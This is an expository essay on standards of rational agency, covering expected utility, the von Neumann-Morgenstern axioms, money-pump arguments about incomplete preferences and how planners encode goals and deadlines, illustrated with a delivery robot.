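# Utility maximisation, goal fulfilment and limited computation as standards of rational agency

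## Agents, goals and expected utility

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use the term "rational agent" for something that chooses well given the information it has. The most common precise definition requires the agent to maximise expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by probability. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed how researchers use the term and found no unified definition in artificial intelligence (AI), but most of the alternatives they describe start from expected utility and relax some of its requirements.

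Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has to bring a parcel to a room on the fourth floor by noon and keep its battery above 20 per cent. We can later ask whether the robot reached its goals and whether it chose the action with the highest expected utility. The delivery time and battery record are enough to answer the first question. To answer the second, we need to know what else the robot could have done, how likely each result was given the information it had, and how much each result was worth. The answers can differ, and much of the dispute about rational agency concerns which of them should decide whether the robot acted rationally.

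### The basic terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give a similar definition in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their standard AI textbook. The definition includes even a pocket calculator, which Russell and Norvig accept because they use the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not to divide the world into agents and everything else. They describe each agent by its function and its program. The agent function is the complete table that pairs every possible history of inputs with an action. For most agents this table would be far too large to write down, but it is still a well-defined mathematical object. The agent program runs on the hardware and produces the actions.

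A goal is a condition that the agent is to bring about or maintain, and the agent either meets it or fails. In *Agent Design Space*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth separate achievement goals, which must hold in some final state, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state the agent passes through. Their example is a robot told to deliver coffee to a colleague and always have power. In the parcel case, delivery is an achievement goal with a deadline. The battery level is a maintenance goal, so a robot whose charge drops to 15 per cent at 10.40 has failed it for good, even if it is back at full charge by noon.

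A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. A goal sorts outcomes into those that achieve it and those that don't. A utility function can also rank outcomes within each class, putting a parcel delivered at 11.30 above one delivered at 11.58, and a parcel delivered ten minutes late well above one dropped down the lift shaft. The literature uses "goal" somewhat loosely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, treats the utility function of an expected utility maximiser as the description of its final goals, so that "goal" covers the whole ranking of outcomes. The narrower sense is more useful for the robot, because it allows an agent to do well by its utility function and still miss a goal.

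The robot can't pick outcomes directly. It picks actions, and an action may lead to several outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of an outcome given that action, and *U(o)* is the outcome's utility.

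Suppose the robot can go up by the lift or by a ramp, with plenty of battery for either. Delivering the parcel before noon has utility 100, and delivering it late has utility 20. The lift gets the robot there on time with probability 0.9, and the ramp, which is often crowded, with probability 0.7. The expected utility of the lift is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. For the ramp it is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. A robot that maximises expected utility takes the lift.

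Now suppose the lift sticks between floors and the parcel arrives at 12.20. The robot missed its goal although it chose the action with the highest expected utility. A second robot that took the ramp for no particular reason, and found it empty, met the goal despite making the worse choice. Russell and Norvig make the same point with a pedestrian who crosses an empty Paris street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner. They don't count his decision as irrational, mainly because nobody could design an agent that always does what turns out to be best. But the definition does not excuse avoidable ignorance. An agent that walks into a busy road without looking has chosen badly, even though none of its inputs showed a lorry, because looking first had the better expected result.

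In engineering, utilities usually start from a performance measure, the outside standard by which a designer or observer scores what an agent brings about. Russell and Norvig want the measure to apply to the state of the environment and never to the agent's opinion of itself, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by deluding itself. Choosing the measure is harder than it looks, as their running example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares shows. If the designer scores it by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, the best policy is to clean the floor, tip the dirt out and clean it again. Awarding a point for every clean square at every time step removes the incentive to do this.

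Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, for every possible history of inputs, selects the action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given those inputs and its built-in knowledge. Whether behaviour is rational therefore depends on the measure, the prior knowledge, the available actions and the inputs so far. Suppose a vacuum cleaner has two squares to clean, and it cleans its current square if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other. It is rational if clean squares earn points, squares stay clean and moves carry no penalty. If each move loses a point, the same machine does badly because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

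Russell later put the idea in terms of utility. Müller (2023), in *Philosophy of AI*, quotes his 2019 statement that "a rational agent acts so as to maximise expected utility". In the same passage, Russell says that the importance of this conclusion is hard to overstate and that AI has mainly been about working out how to build such machines. Müller adds that this does not imply selfishness, since an agent can attach high utility to somebody else's happiness.

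The definition captures instrumental rationality, which is choosing suitable means to given ends without judging the ends. A robot carrying stolen goods can be as rational in this sense as one carrying medicine. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the separation between ability and goals with chess computers, which all have the same goal but vary widely in ability. In the usual model, the objective comes from outside the system and stays fixed however good the system becomes at reaching it. Müller and Cannon argue that intelligence in the fuller, human sense would also include reflecting on goals and sometimes revising them, which the instrumental notion leaves out.

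The theory is also normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents it as an account of how people should decide, and notes that classical economists often used it to describe how people do decide. Evidence that shoppers or investors fail to maximise expected utility is a problem for the descriptive use but, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out, does not contradict the normative one.

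### Why Russell and Norvig rank utility above goals

Russell and Norvig describe four basic designs for an agent, each more general than the one before. A simple reflex agent responds to its current input by a fixed rule, such as braking when the car in front brakes. It can fail when it can't see everything that matters. A vacuum cleaner without a location sensor, for instance, may try forever to move left from the leftmost square. A model-based reflex agent keeps a record of the parts of the world it can't currently observe, and applies its rules to that record.

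A goal-based agent also has a description of the situations it should reach, and works out which actions would lead there. In Russell and Norvig's example, an automated taxi at a junction needs a destination as well as information about the road to decide whether to turn left or right. This design needs more computation than a set of reflexes, but it is much easier to redirect. To send the taxi somewhere else, the operator changes the goal, whereas a reflex agent would need new rules for when to turn.

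Utility-based agents rank highest. "Goals alone are not enough to generate high-quality behavior in most environments", Russell and Norvig write, first because many routes will get the taxi to its destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. The goal of reaching the destination doesn't rank these routes. They then describe two kinds of case in which goals are inadequate but a utility function still supports a rational decision. In one, the goals conflict, as speed and safety do for the taxi (and as punctuality and battery charge may for the delivery robot), and the utility function sets the trade-off. In the other, the agent has several goals and can't be certain of achieving any of them, and the utility function lets it weigh the likelihood of success against the importance of each goal.

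How far this argument applies depends on what people want from the agent. If the office doesn't care whether the parcel arrives at 11.30 or 11.58, the robot loses nothing by ignoring the difference. The case of uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because even a robot with a single yes-or-no goal must choose between a 90 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of meeting it.

Russell and Norvig also qualify the ranking. They describe the utility function as essentially an internal version of the performance measure, and they claim only that if the two agree, an agent that maximises its utility will be rational by the external measure. A robot can maximise a badly specified utility function and still be useless. An agent can also be rational without an explicit utility function. The two-square vacuum cleaner follows only a rule about dirt and movement, yet under the right conditions no other agent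 has a higher expected score.

Agents are still described in terms of goals as well as utility. According to *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), the AI community has for decades defined an intelligent agent as one that acts effectively and purposefully to achieve goals. Müller quotes a well-known definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and places it in the tradition of expected utility theory. Many writers evidently treat the two descriptions as interchangeable, although they differ in cases like the stuck lift.

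### Standard and procedure

A standard determines which choices count as rational, while a procedure is the method an agent uses to make its choices. Most agents that satisfy a standard do so without using it as a procedure. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can satisfy a standard that appears nowhere in its program.

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White has a strategy that guarantees a win, or Black has one, or each player can force at least a draw. The same reasoning applies to any position, so every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. A move is therefore a mistake if it turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. No human player computes this during a game. A grandmaster chooses by recognising patterns and calculating a few lines ahead, but the standard still applies to her move. For endings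 with only a few pieces left, computers have tabulated the result of every position, so anyone can look up whether her move was correct.

In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, but leaves open the internal process that leads to the choice. Somebody walking to a shop to buy soap could at any moment turn round, start running, check their shoelaces or hum the national anthem. Some authors take the principle to require that the walker consider all these options, with all their consequences, at every step, but on Schwarz's reading it does not.

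He goes further and suggests that the principle will often favour acting without calculating. Suppose an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down, compute the expected utility of each turn, and then take the better one. The third option also ends in a left or right turn, but it takes extra time and effort. So whichever turn is better generally has a higher expected utility than stopping to calculate.

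But the agent still doesn't know which way to turn. Schwarz calls this a puzzle and gives only a partial answer. The agents in the idealised model are already certain of everything that follows from their evidence, so they have nothing left to calculate. For real people, he suggests that habits, plans and rules of thumb may be efficient ways to arrive at the acts they would have chosen after a full calculation. Brushing one's teeth every morning, for example, takes no deliberation and is probably the right choice nearly every time.

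The standard and the procedure are easy to confuse in AI because engineers sometimes build the standard into the machine. Russell and Norvig's utility-based agent follows the formula step by step. It estimates probabilities, multiplies them by utilities and takes the action with the largest total. In their terms, the standard applies to the agent function, the table of inputs and actions, while the procedure belongs to the agent program. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi draw a similar line between rational behaviour and rational reasoning, and note that researchers mostly assess behaviour, which is easier to observe.

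### The objections and the rival standards

Critics have raised two main objections to expected utility as the standard of rational agency. The first is that it concerns only the consistency of an agent's preferences and leaves out substantive goals, so it determines neither what the agent is trying to achieve nor whether the agent succeeds. The second is that finding the action with the highest expected utility takes more computation than any real agent can perform, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a serious drawback of the classical picture.

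The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon proposed bounded rationality, a standard for agents with limited information, time, memory and computing power, which allows them to settle for an option that is good enough. Other researchers keep maximisation but account for the time and computation that thinking takes, for example by asking which program would yield the highest expected utility on the agent's hardware. A different approach states the standard in terms of goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025), for example, characterises an agent by the goals it can achieve and its rate of failure, without assuming the axioms from which expected utility is usually derived.

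## Why expected utility became the standard

People averaged over the possible results of a gamble long before anyone could show that a rational agent has to. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a puzzle that textbooks now describe with a coin. A player flips the coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every head. The average prize is infinite, because each prize doubles as its probability halves, but few people would pay more than a modest sum to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the money instead of the money itself, since the same gain is worth less to a rich player than to a poor one. This dealt with the puzzle but didn't explain why an agent should average at all, rather than, say, judge a gamble by its worst possible result or its most likely one.

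The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the most influential argument for expected utility in the 1940s. They set down four conditions on an agent's preferences, none of which involve utility or averages, and proved that any agent that meets them behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Much of expected utility's standing comes from this theorem and from arguments that an agent that breaks the conditions can end up paying money for nothing.

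### The four axioms and the theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, so "90 per cent on time, 10 per cent late" is a lottery, and so is a certain outcome. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. If it also weakly prefers Y to X, it is indifferent. If it does not, it strictly prefers X. The philosopher Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the four conditions, or axioms, roughly as follows (the examples are new):

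- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Somebody choosing between a job in Leeds and a job in Lisbon must prefer one or be indifferent, and can't say that the two don't compare.
- Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. Somebody who likes tea more than coffee and coffee more than water likes tea more than water.
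- Independence: an agent that strictly prefers X to Y keeps that preference when both become part of a gamble with the same alternative Z at the same odds. Somebody who likes tea more than coffee would rather flip a coin for tea or water than for coffee or water.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. Somebody who likes £20 more than £10, and £10 more than a broken leg, would give up a certain £10 for the £20 at a small enough risk of the broken leg.

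If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *U* such that the agent weakly prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when *L* has at least as much expected utility:

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{o} L(o)\,U(o) \;\ge\; \sum_{o} M(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *L(o)* and *M(o)* are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome *o*. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any of the axioms can't be represented this way. In this literature, "coherence" means satisfying such conditions.

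The delivery robot's utilities can be derived from its preferences over gambles. The best outcome, a parcel delivered on time, is assigned utility 100, and the worst, a parcel dropped down the lift shaft, utility 0. The utility of late delivery depends on which gamble between these two outcomes the robot likes exactly as much as late delivery for certain. If that gamble has a 20 per cent chance of delivery on time and an 80 per cent chance of the lift shaft, late delivery has utility 20.

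The lift gives a 90 per cent chance of delivery on time and a 10 per cent chance of late delivery. Given the axioms, we can replace "late" by the gamble that the robot likes equally well. The lift is then as good as a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92 per cent chance of the best outcome and an 8 per cent chance of the worst. By the same replacement, the ramp, with its 70 per cent chance of delivery on time, is as good as a 76 per cent chance of the best outcome. The robot prefers the better chance, so it takes the lift. The 92 and 76 per cent are the expected utilities that the formula gave earlier, but the robot reached them here without a rule about averaging.

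*Math for AI safety* notes that the utility function is unique up to scale and zero point, so *aU* + *b*, with *a* positive, represents the same preferences as *U*. Converting the robot's utilities as if from Celsius to Fahrenheit turns 100, 20 and 0 into 212, 68 and 32, and the lift still has the higher expected utility, 197.6 against 168.8. Calling delivery on time "five times as good" as late delivery would be a mistake, because that ratio changes with the scale. Ratios of differences stay the same, so on both scales the step from late to on time is four times the step from the lift shaft to late.

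Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, but the statistician Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that derives probabilities as well as utilities from the agent's preferences. An observer could in principle work out from an agent's choices alone how likely it thinks each event is and how it ranks the results. AI researchers have another reason to use the framework, because reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. *Math for AI safety* cautions, however, that a trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its own objective.

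### Two readings of the utility function

Many economists treat the utility function as only a summary of an agent's preferences. On this view, it is circular to say that the robot prefers the lift because the lift has more expected utility, since having more expected utility just means being preferred. Other writers take utility to measure how strongly the agent desires each outcome. Preferences then depend on utility, so a difference in expected utility can explain why the agent prefers one option.

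The two readings differ in how they explain someone turning down a fair bet. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1. Her preference means that the utility of $50 is above 0.5. If utility only summarises her preferences, there is nothing further to explain. If it measures desire, there are at least two possible explanations. She may want the second $50 less than the first. Or she may want every dollar equally but also dislike risk, so that her desire for $50 is exactly half her desire for $100 even though its von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is above 0.5. The theorem can't distinguish these cases because it uses only her preferences between lotteries. Concluding that a rational agent maximises its average strength of desire requires a further argument against disliking risk for its own sake.

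How utility is interpreted also affects how far the main objections to expected utility apply. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz points out that if preferences come first, the requirement to maximise expected utility reduces to constraints on preferences and, through them, on choices. He adds that one might hope even real people can reliably satisfy those constraints without calculating anything. This weakens the objection that maximising expected utility takes too much computation. But the utility function then contains nothing beyond the preferences used to construct it, so a critic who wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve learns little from it. Treating utility as strength of desire gives that critic a better answer, but it requires finding out what the agent desires and how strongly.

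### Paying to go round in a circle

The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, so the axioms also need a defence. The best-known defence is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with inconsistent preferences pays for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a story set in 1955, in which a university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige is worth the slightly lower salary. But she prefers assistant to full professor, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the prestige.

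She pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to move up to associate professor, and a third $20 to move back to full professor. She preferred each new position to the one she gave up, but she now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

Schwarz, who tells the story with swaps at a penny each, warns that this simple form of the argument has a serious flaw. The candidate loses only because she considers each trade on its own. Suppose she knows all the offers in advance and, for simplicity, only the last one costs money. She can then reason backwards from the last offer, where she would pay $20 to go from associate to full professor. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her a full professor with $20 less, which she likes less than staying an assistant professor, so she would refuse it. Knowing this,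 she accepts the first offer, becomes an assistant professor and stops there, having paid nothing.

Gustafsson's answer is to have the dean ask for the money first. The dean begins by offering to end the meeting and let the candidate keep her full professorship if she pays $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate professorship, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant professorship, both free of charge. Reasoning backwards again, she sees that she would accept the last offer. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant professor, and would take associate. So her choice at the start is between a full professorship minus $20 and an associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship by more than $20, so she pays, even though she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

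This version also avoids a weakness in earlier money pumps against agents with foresight, which assumed that the agent would keep choosing rationally, and keep trusting itself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) explain in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that this assumption is unnecessary if the choice that backward reasoning recommends always ends the series of trades. A longer series of offers can also get the candidate to pay over a million dollars at the start, provided that adding a small sum to every option doesn't change her preferences.

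Paying the $20 is sensible given the candidate's preferences. Gustafsson criticises the preferences themselves, because only their circular structure stops the candidate from carrying out the free plan.

She might reply that "full professor minus $20, when I could have had it for free" is a different outcome from "full professor minus $20", and that she likes it less than being an associate professor. Gustafsson objects that if an agent may divide outcomes as finely as it likes, no series of choices will count as inconsistent (a problem related to the claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function). He proposes to treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that rationality requires it here. This answer depends on a prior view, not given by the axioms, about what an agent may reasonably care about.

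It is also unclear how much the threat of exploitation matters in practice. To Gustafsson, it doesn't matter whether the candidate ever meets such a dean, because he thinks being rational should not depend on luck. *Math for AI safety* makes the more practical claim that competition may over time select against agents with exploitable inconsistencies. The evidence for this is mixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility, and by von Widekind on how such preferences can be evolutionarily stable.

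### Options that an agent can't rank

A money pump for completeness is harder to build, because an agent that can't rank two options has no strict preference between them for a trader to exploit. Thornley illustrates how this differs from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot once someone adds a dollar to it. But an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after someone adds a dollar to the egg. In that case, the agent has what Gustafsson and Thornley call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

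This answers the common objection that an agent always has to choose something, and that its choice shows its preference. An agent with a gap in its preferences can choose arbitrarily. To tell a gap from indifference, an observer has to change one option slightly and see whether the agent still has no preference. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the underlying preferences are complete.

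The simplest attempt to exploit a gap in someone's preferences uses a slightly worse version of one option. A trader offers a collector the album for her egg, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the egg. He then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She may accept again, since losing a dollar isn't enough to make her prefer the album. She then has the egg back but has lost a dollar. However, her preferences don't require her to accept either trade, and if she stops after the first, she has only exchanged the egg for the album.

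Gustafsson therefore adds a principle of precaution. At the first trade, going ahead can't lead to anything the collector prefers to the egg, and it could lead to something she likes less, namely the egg minus a dollar. He concludes that she should refuse. This protects her from the simple scheme, but it also allows him to construct another in which, he argues, she has to pay. The trader makes up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

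1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg for free.

Again she reasons backwards. At the fourth offer she has a gap between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the album. By the principle of precaution she would accept the third offer. So at the second offer she would be choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might again choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg minus $2, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. By the same principle she would pay the dollar, although she could have kept the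 egg for nothing.

### Thornley's rule and the replies to it

Thornley answers that an agent with gaps can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. In the simple scheme, a collector who has given up the egg will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album and loses nothing.

The rule also protects the collector from the four offers. By the fourth offer she has already turned down the album, so she won't accept the album minus a dollar. She therefore knows that she will keep the egg if she refuses the third offer, and she has no reason to accept it as a precaution. At the second offer the rule forbids paying $2, because she has just refused to pay $1. She ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing for either.

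Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose an agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only if it excluded B, because the agent prefers A to B, and left C, which the agent likes less than B. But then, by transitivity, the agent prefers A to both B and C, so it would have taken A if it had seen this choice coming.

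Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. In his view, only the options still open should guide a choice, and the egg the collector gave up earlier is a sunk cost. He also rejects the more general strategy of avoiding money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it.

The comparison with sunk costs is weaker here than it looks. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive chooses what she likes less because of what she has already spent, whereas the collector has no preference between her remaining options and uses the past only to decide between them. One can still hold that rationality forbids even this, but the argument for completeness then depends on a substantial assumption about choice over time.

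Within a single series of trades, an agent that follows the rule can look as if it had complete preferences, but the difference shows up across separate decisions. Suppose the collector chooses the egg over the album on Monday, and the album over the egg plus a dollar on Tuesday. No fixed utility function fits both choices, because the egg would have to be worth at least as much as the album, and the album at least as much as the egg plus a dollar. Yet neither choice left her with something she likes less than what she turned down. If the decisions came in the opposite order, and she remembered on Tuesday what she had refused on Monday, the rule would stop her from taking the egg alone. So the longer an agent applies the rule without forgetting, the more its choices may resemble those of an agent with a complete ranking. Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent's decisions all have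 to be consistent with one another.

Thornley mainly criticises an argument common in AI safety research. According to this argument, supposed "coherence theorems" establish that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own preferences. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies, so they will be expected utility maximisers. Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not refer to losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, does concern strategies that do worse than an alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. He traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro overlooked completeness. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since *Math for AI safety*, written three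 years after Thornley's critique, still uses "coherence theorem" for any derivation of utility maximisation from axioms.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sides with Thornley and reports that Petersen (2023) turned the reply into a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The paper also reports that many decision theorists require only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that someone could fill in the gaps to produce a coherent set of preferences. The collector meets this requirement, because one could rank the egg well above or well below the album without changing any preference she already has.

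*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), by contrast, defends completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up completeness when an agent has several competing utilities. It also criticises the usual way of collecting the human preferences used to train AI systems, in which people comparing two answers generally have to pick one and can't say that the two are incomparable. According to the paper, forcing such choices can make a fully rational person appear only boundedly rational.

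The dispute affects the other axioms too. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson describes the one for continuity as only "almost" a money pump, and had already argued in an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the money pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. The argument against circular preferences does not depend on completeness, and it is the best supported of the group. But a ban on circular preferences is much weaker than the four axioms together, and many agents that respect it do not maximise expected utility.

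### What consistency leaves open

Even if every money-pump argument succeeded, together they would show only that an agent's preferences should be consistent with one another. Suppose a delivery robot had the utilities reversed, so that a parcel down the lift shaft was worth 100, late delivery 20 and on-time delivery 0. Its preferences would still be complete, transitive, independent and continuous, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires, and no trader could exploit it. But it would drop every parcel it could down the shaft, and its owner would regard it as a complete failure.

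The money pumps also require the agent to know the whole series of offers and have enough computing power to reason backwards through it. Thornley notes that if an agent lacks this knowledge or ability, its losses do not necessarily show that its preferences are defective. The arguments therefore apply most clearly to agents that can think far enough ahead.

Gustafsson considers whether completeness is too demanding for limited minds, which can't store a ranking of every pair of options. He compares an agent to a pocket calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a small procedure for working out any sum when needed. An agent could likewise have a procedure for comparing any two options. This analogy addresses storage, but not how long the procedure takes. A calculator adds two numbers almost instantly, but the axioms don't guarantee that an agent can compare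 two courses of action before it has to act.

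## What goals can and cannot express

The simplest way to turn a goal into a utility function is to give utility 1 to every outcome that meets the goal and 0 to every outcome that doesn't. The expected utility of an action is then its probability of success:

$$EU(a) = 1 \cdot P(\text{success} \mid a) + 0 \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid a) = P(\text{success} \mid a)$$

Suppose all that matters is that a robot gets a parcel upstairs by noon. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the lift scores 0.9 and the ramp 0.7, so the robot takes the lift. It would make the same choice with any other two values, provided success had the higher one.

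This translation doesn't fit everything people call a goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example of a dangerous AI is a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paper clips. Dennis (2020) points out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that some branches of AI use the word differently. In AI planning, where a program works out a course of action in advance, a goal is usually a yes-or-no condition, closer to "enough paper clips" than to "maximise paper clips".

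Suppose "enough" means 1,000 paperclips. A maximiser gains utility from every further clip, but under the goal, 5,000 clips are no better than 1,000, and 999 are as bad as none. An agent that maximises its probability of success may not stop at 1,000, however. If its counter is unreliable, it may be only 98 per cent sure that it has enough, and ten spare clips might raise that to 99.9 per cent. Because the utility function assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure, with no penalty for spares, making them increases expected utility. To get the agent to stop, its designer has to penalise further work or let it accept 98 per cent.

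Vaguer goals are hard to express in either form. Dennis describes a gap between a utility function, which needs a measurable quantity, and an everyday goal such as serving humanity. Replacing "as much as possible" with "enough" doesn't close the gap, because somebody still has to decide in which states of the world humanity has been served.

### Deadlines, partial success and cost

In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) asked when the plan most likely to reach the goal is also the plan with the highest expected utility. They report that this is guaranteed only if the utility function has just two values, a high one for success and a low one for failure.

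When outcomes can have three different values, the plan most likely to achieve a goal may not have the highest expected utility. Suppose a parcel is due by noon, and delivering it at 11.30 is worth 100, at 11.58 is worth 90, and late is worth 20. One plan delivers at 11.58 with probability 0.91, another delivers at 11.30 with probability 0.90, and both otherwise deliver late. The first is more likely to meet the deadline, but its expected utility is 0.91 × 90 + 0.09 × 20 = 83.7, compared with 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 20 = 92 for the second.

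Planning researchers mostly accepted this limitation. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of three AI planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if the goal held when the plan finished, and all successful plans were equally good. That definition can't express instructions such as "be there by noon, though slightly late is acceptable", "bring these three books, or two if one is out on loan" or "run these errands, but save fuel". It also ignores everything that happens before the plan ends, so it can't express the requirement that a robot's battery stay above 20 per cent throughout.

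Haddawy and Hanks still wanted to keep goals, because a planner can work backwards from them. It can look for an action that would achieve the goal, then for an action that would make that one possible, and so on back to the present. A planner that can only compare complete outcomes has to build whole plans first, and the comparison doesn't show how to improve either plan. Haddawy and Hanks therefore built the utility function from separate functions for each goal and for the resources used.

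*Utility-Directed Planning* applies a similar model to deadlines. Each goal has a value and a decay function, which stays at 1 until the deadline and falls afterwards. If a parcel is due at 12.00, on-time delivery is worth 100, and the decay function falls in a straight line to zero at 12.25, then delivery at 12.05 is worth 80 and delivery at 12.20 is worth 20.

A planner can account for cost by first maximising the probability of reaching its goal and using cost only to break ties. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object to this rule with the case of someone who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. She can walk 10,000 metres upstream to a bridge and cross safely, or walk part of the way and swim. The further she walks before swimming, the smaller the risk that the current carries her over the falls. The rule requires her to walk to the bridge, however small the risk of swimming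 from halfway. Freire and Delgado prove that a planner following this rule can accept an arbitrarily large increase in expected cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the probability of success.

They propose a utility function that adds a constant for reaching the goal to a bounded utility of cost:

$$U = u(C) + K \cdot [\text{goal reached}]$$

Here *C* is the total cost, *u* falls as the cost rises, and the bracket is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. If *K* is larger than the whole range of *u*, the agent prefers any success, whatever its cost, to any failure. But it will accept a slightly lower chance of success if that saves enough cost. Suppose *u* varies by at most 1 and *K* is 9. Then no saving can justify giving up a certain success for a plan that succeeds 90 per cent of the time or less, but a large enough saving may justify a plan that succeeds 95 per cent of the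 time.

### Two goals and two routes

Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between two new routes. Route A is quick but steep, and route B is slower but nearly flat.

| | Parcel delivered by noon | Battery stays above 20 per cent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Route B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 |

Neither route is better for both goals, so the list of goals doesn't settle the choice. If each goal is worth 1, a route's score is the expected number of goals the robot will meet, and B scores higher, by 1.70 to 1.45. If the parcel is worth *w* times as much as the battery, A scores 0.95*w* + 0.50 and B scores 0.80*w* + 0.90, so A scores higher when *w* is above about 2.67. An office that sends blood samples by robot might well set *w* above that figure, while one that sends stationery probably wouldn't.

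The designer could avoid weights by setting a single goal that the robot meets only if it satisfies both conditions. Route A then succeeds at most half the time, because the robot fails the battery condition that often. Route B succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time, because the chances of failing each condition add up to 30 per cent. B therefore wins, but only because the combined goal ranks a robot that delivers on time with 19 per cent charge no higher than one that loses the parcel and runs out of charge.

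Ranking the goals isn't enough either. If the office says only that the parcel matters more, *w* could be 2, in which case B scores higher, 2.50 to 2.40, or 3, in which case A scores higher, 3.35 to 3.30. A strict parcel-first rule would choose A even if A were certain to flatten the battery and B were only slightly less likely to deliver on time.

### Goals as preferences, other things equal

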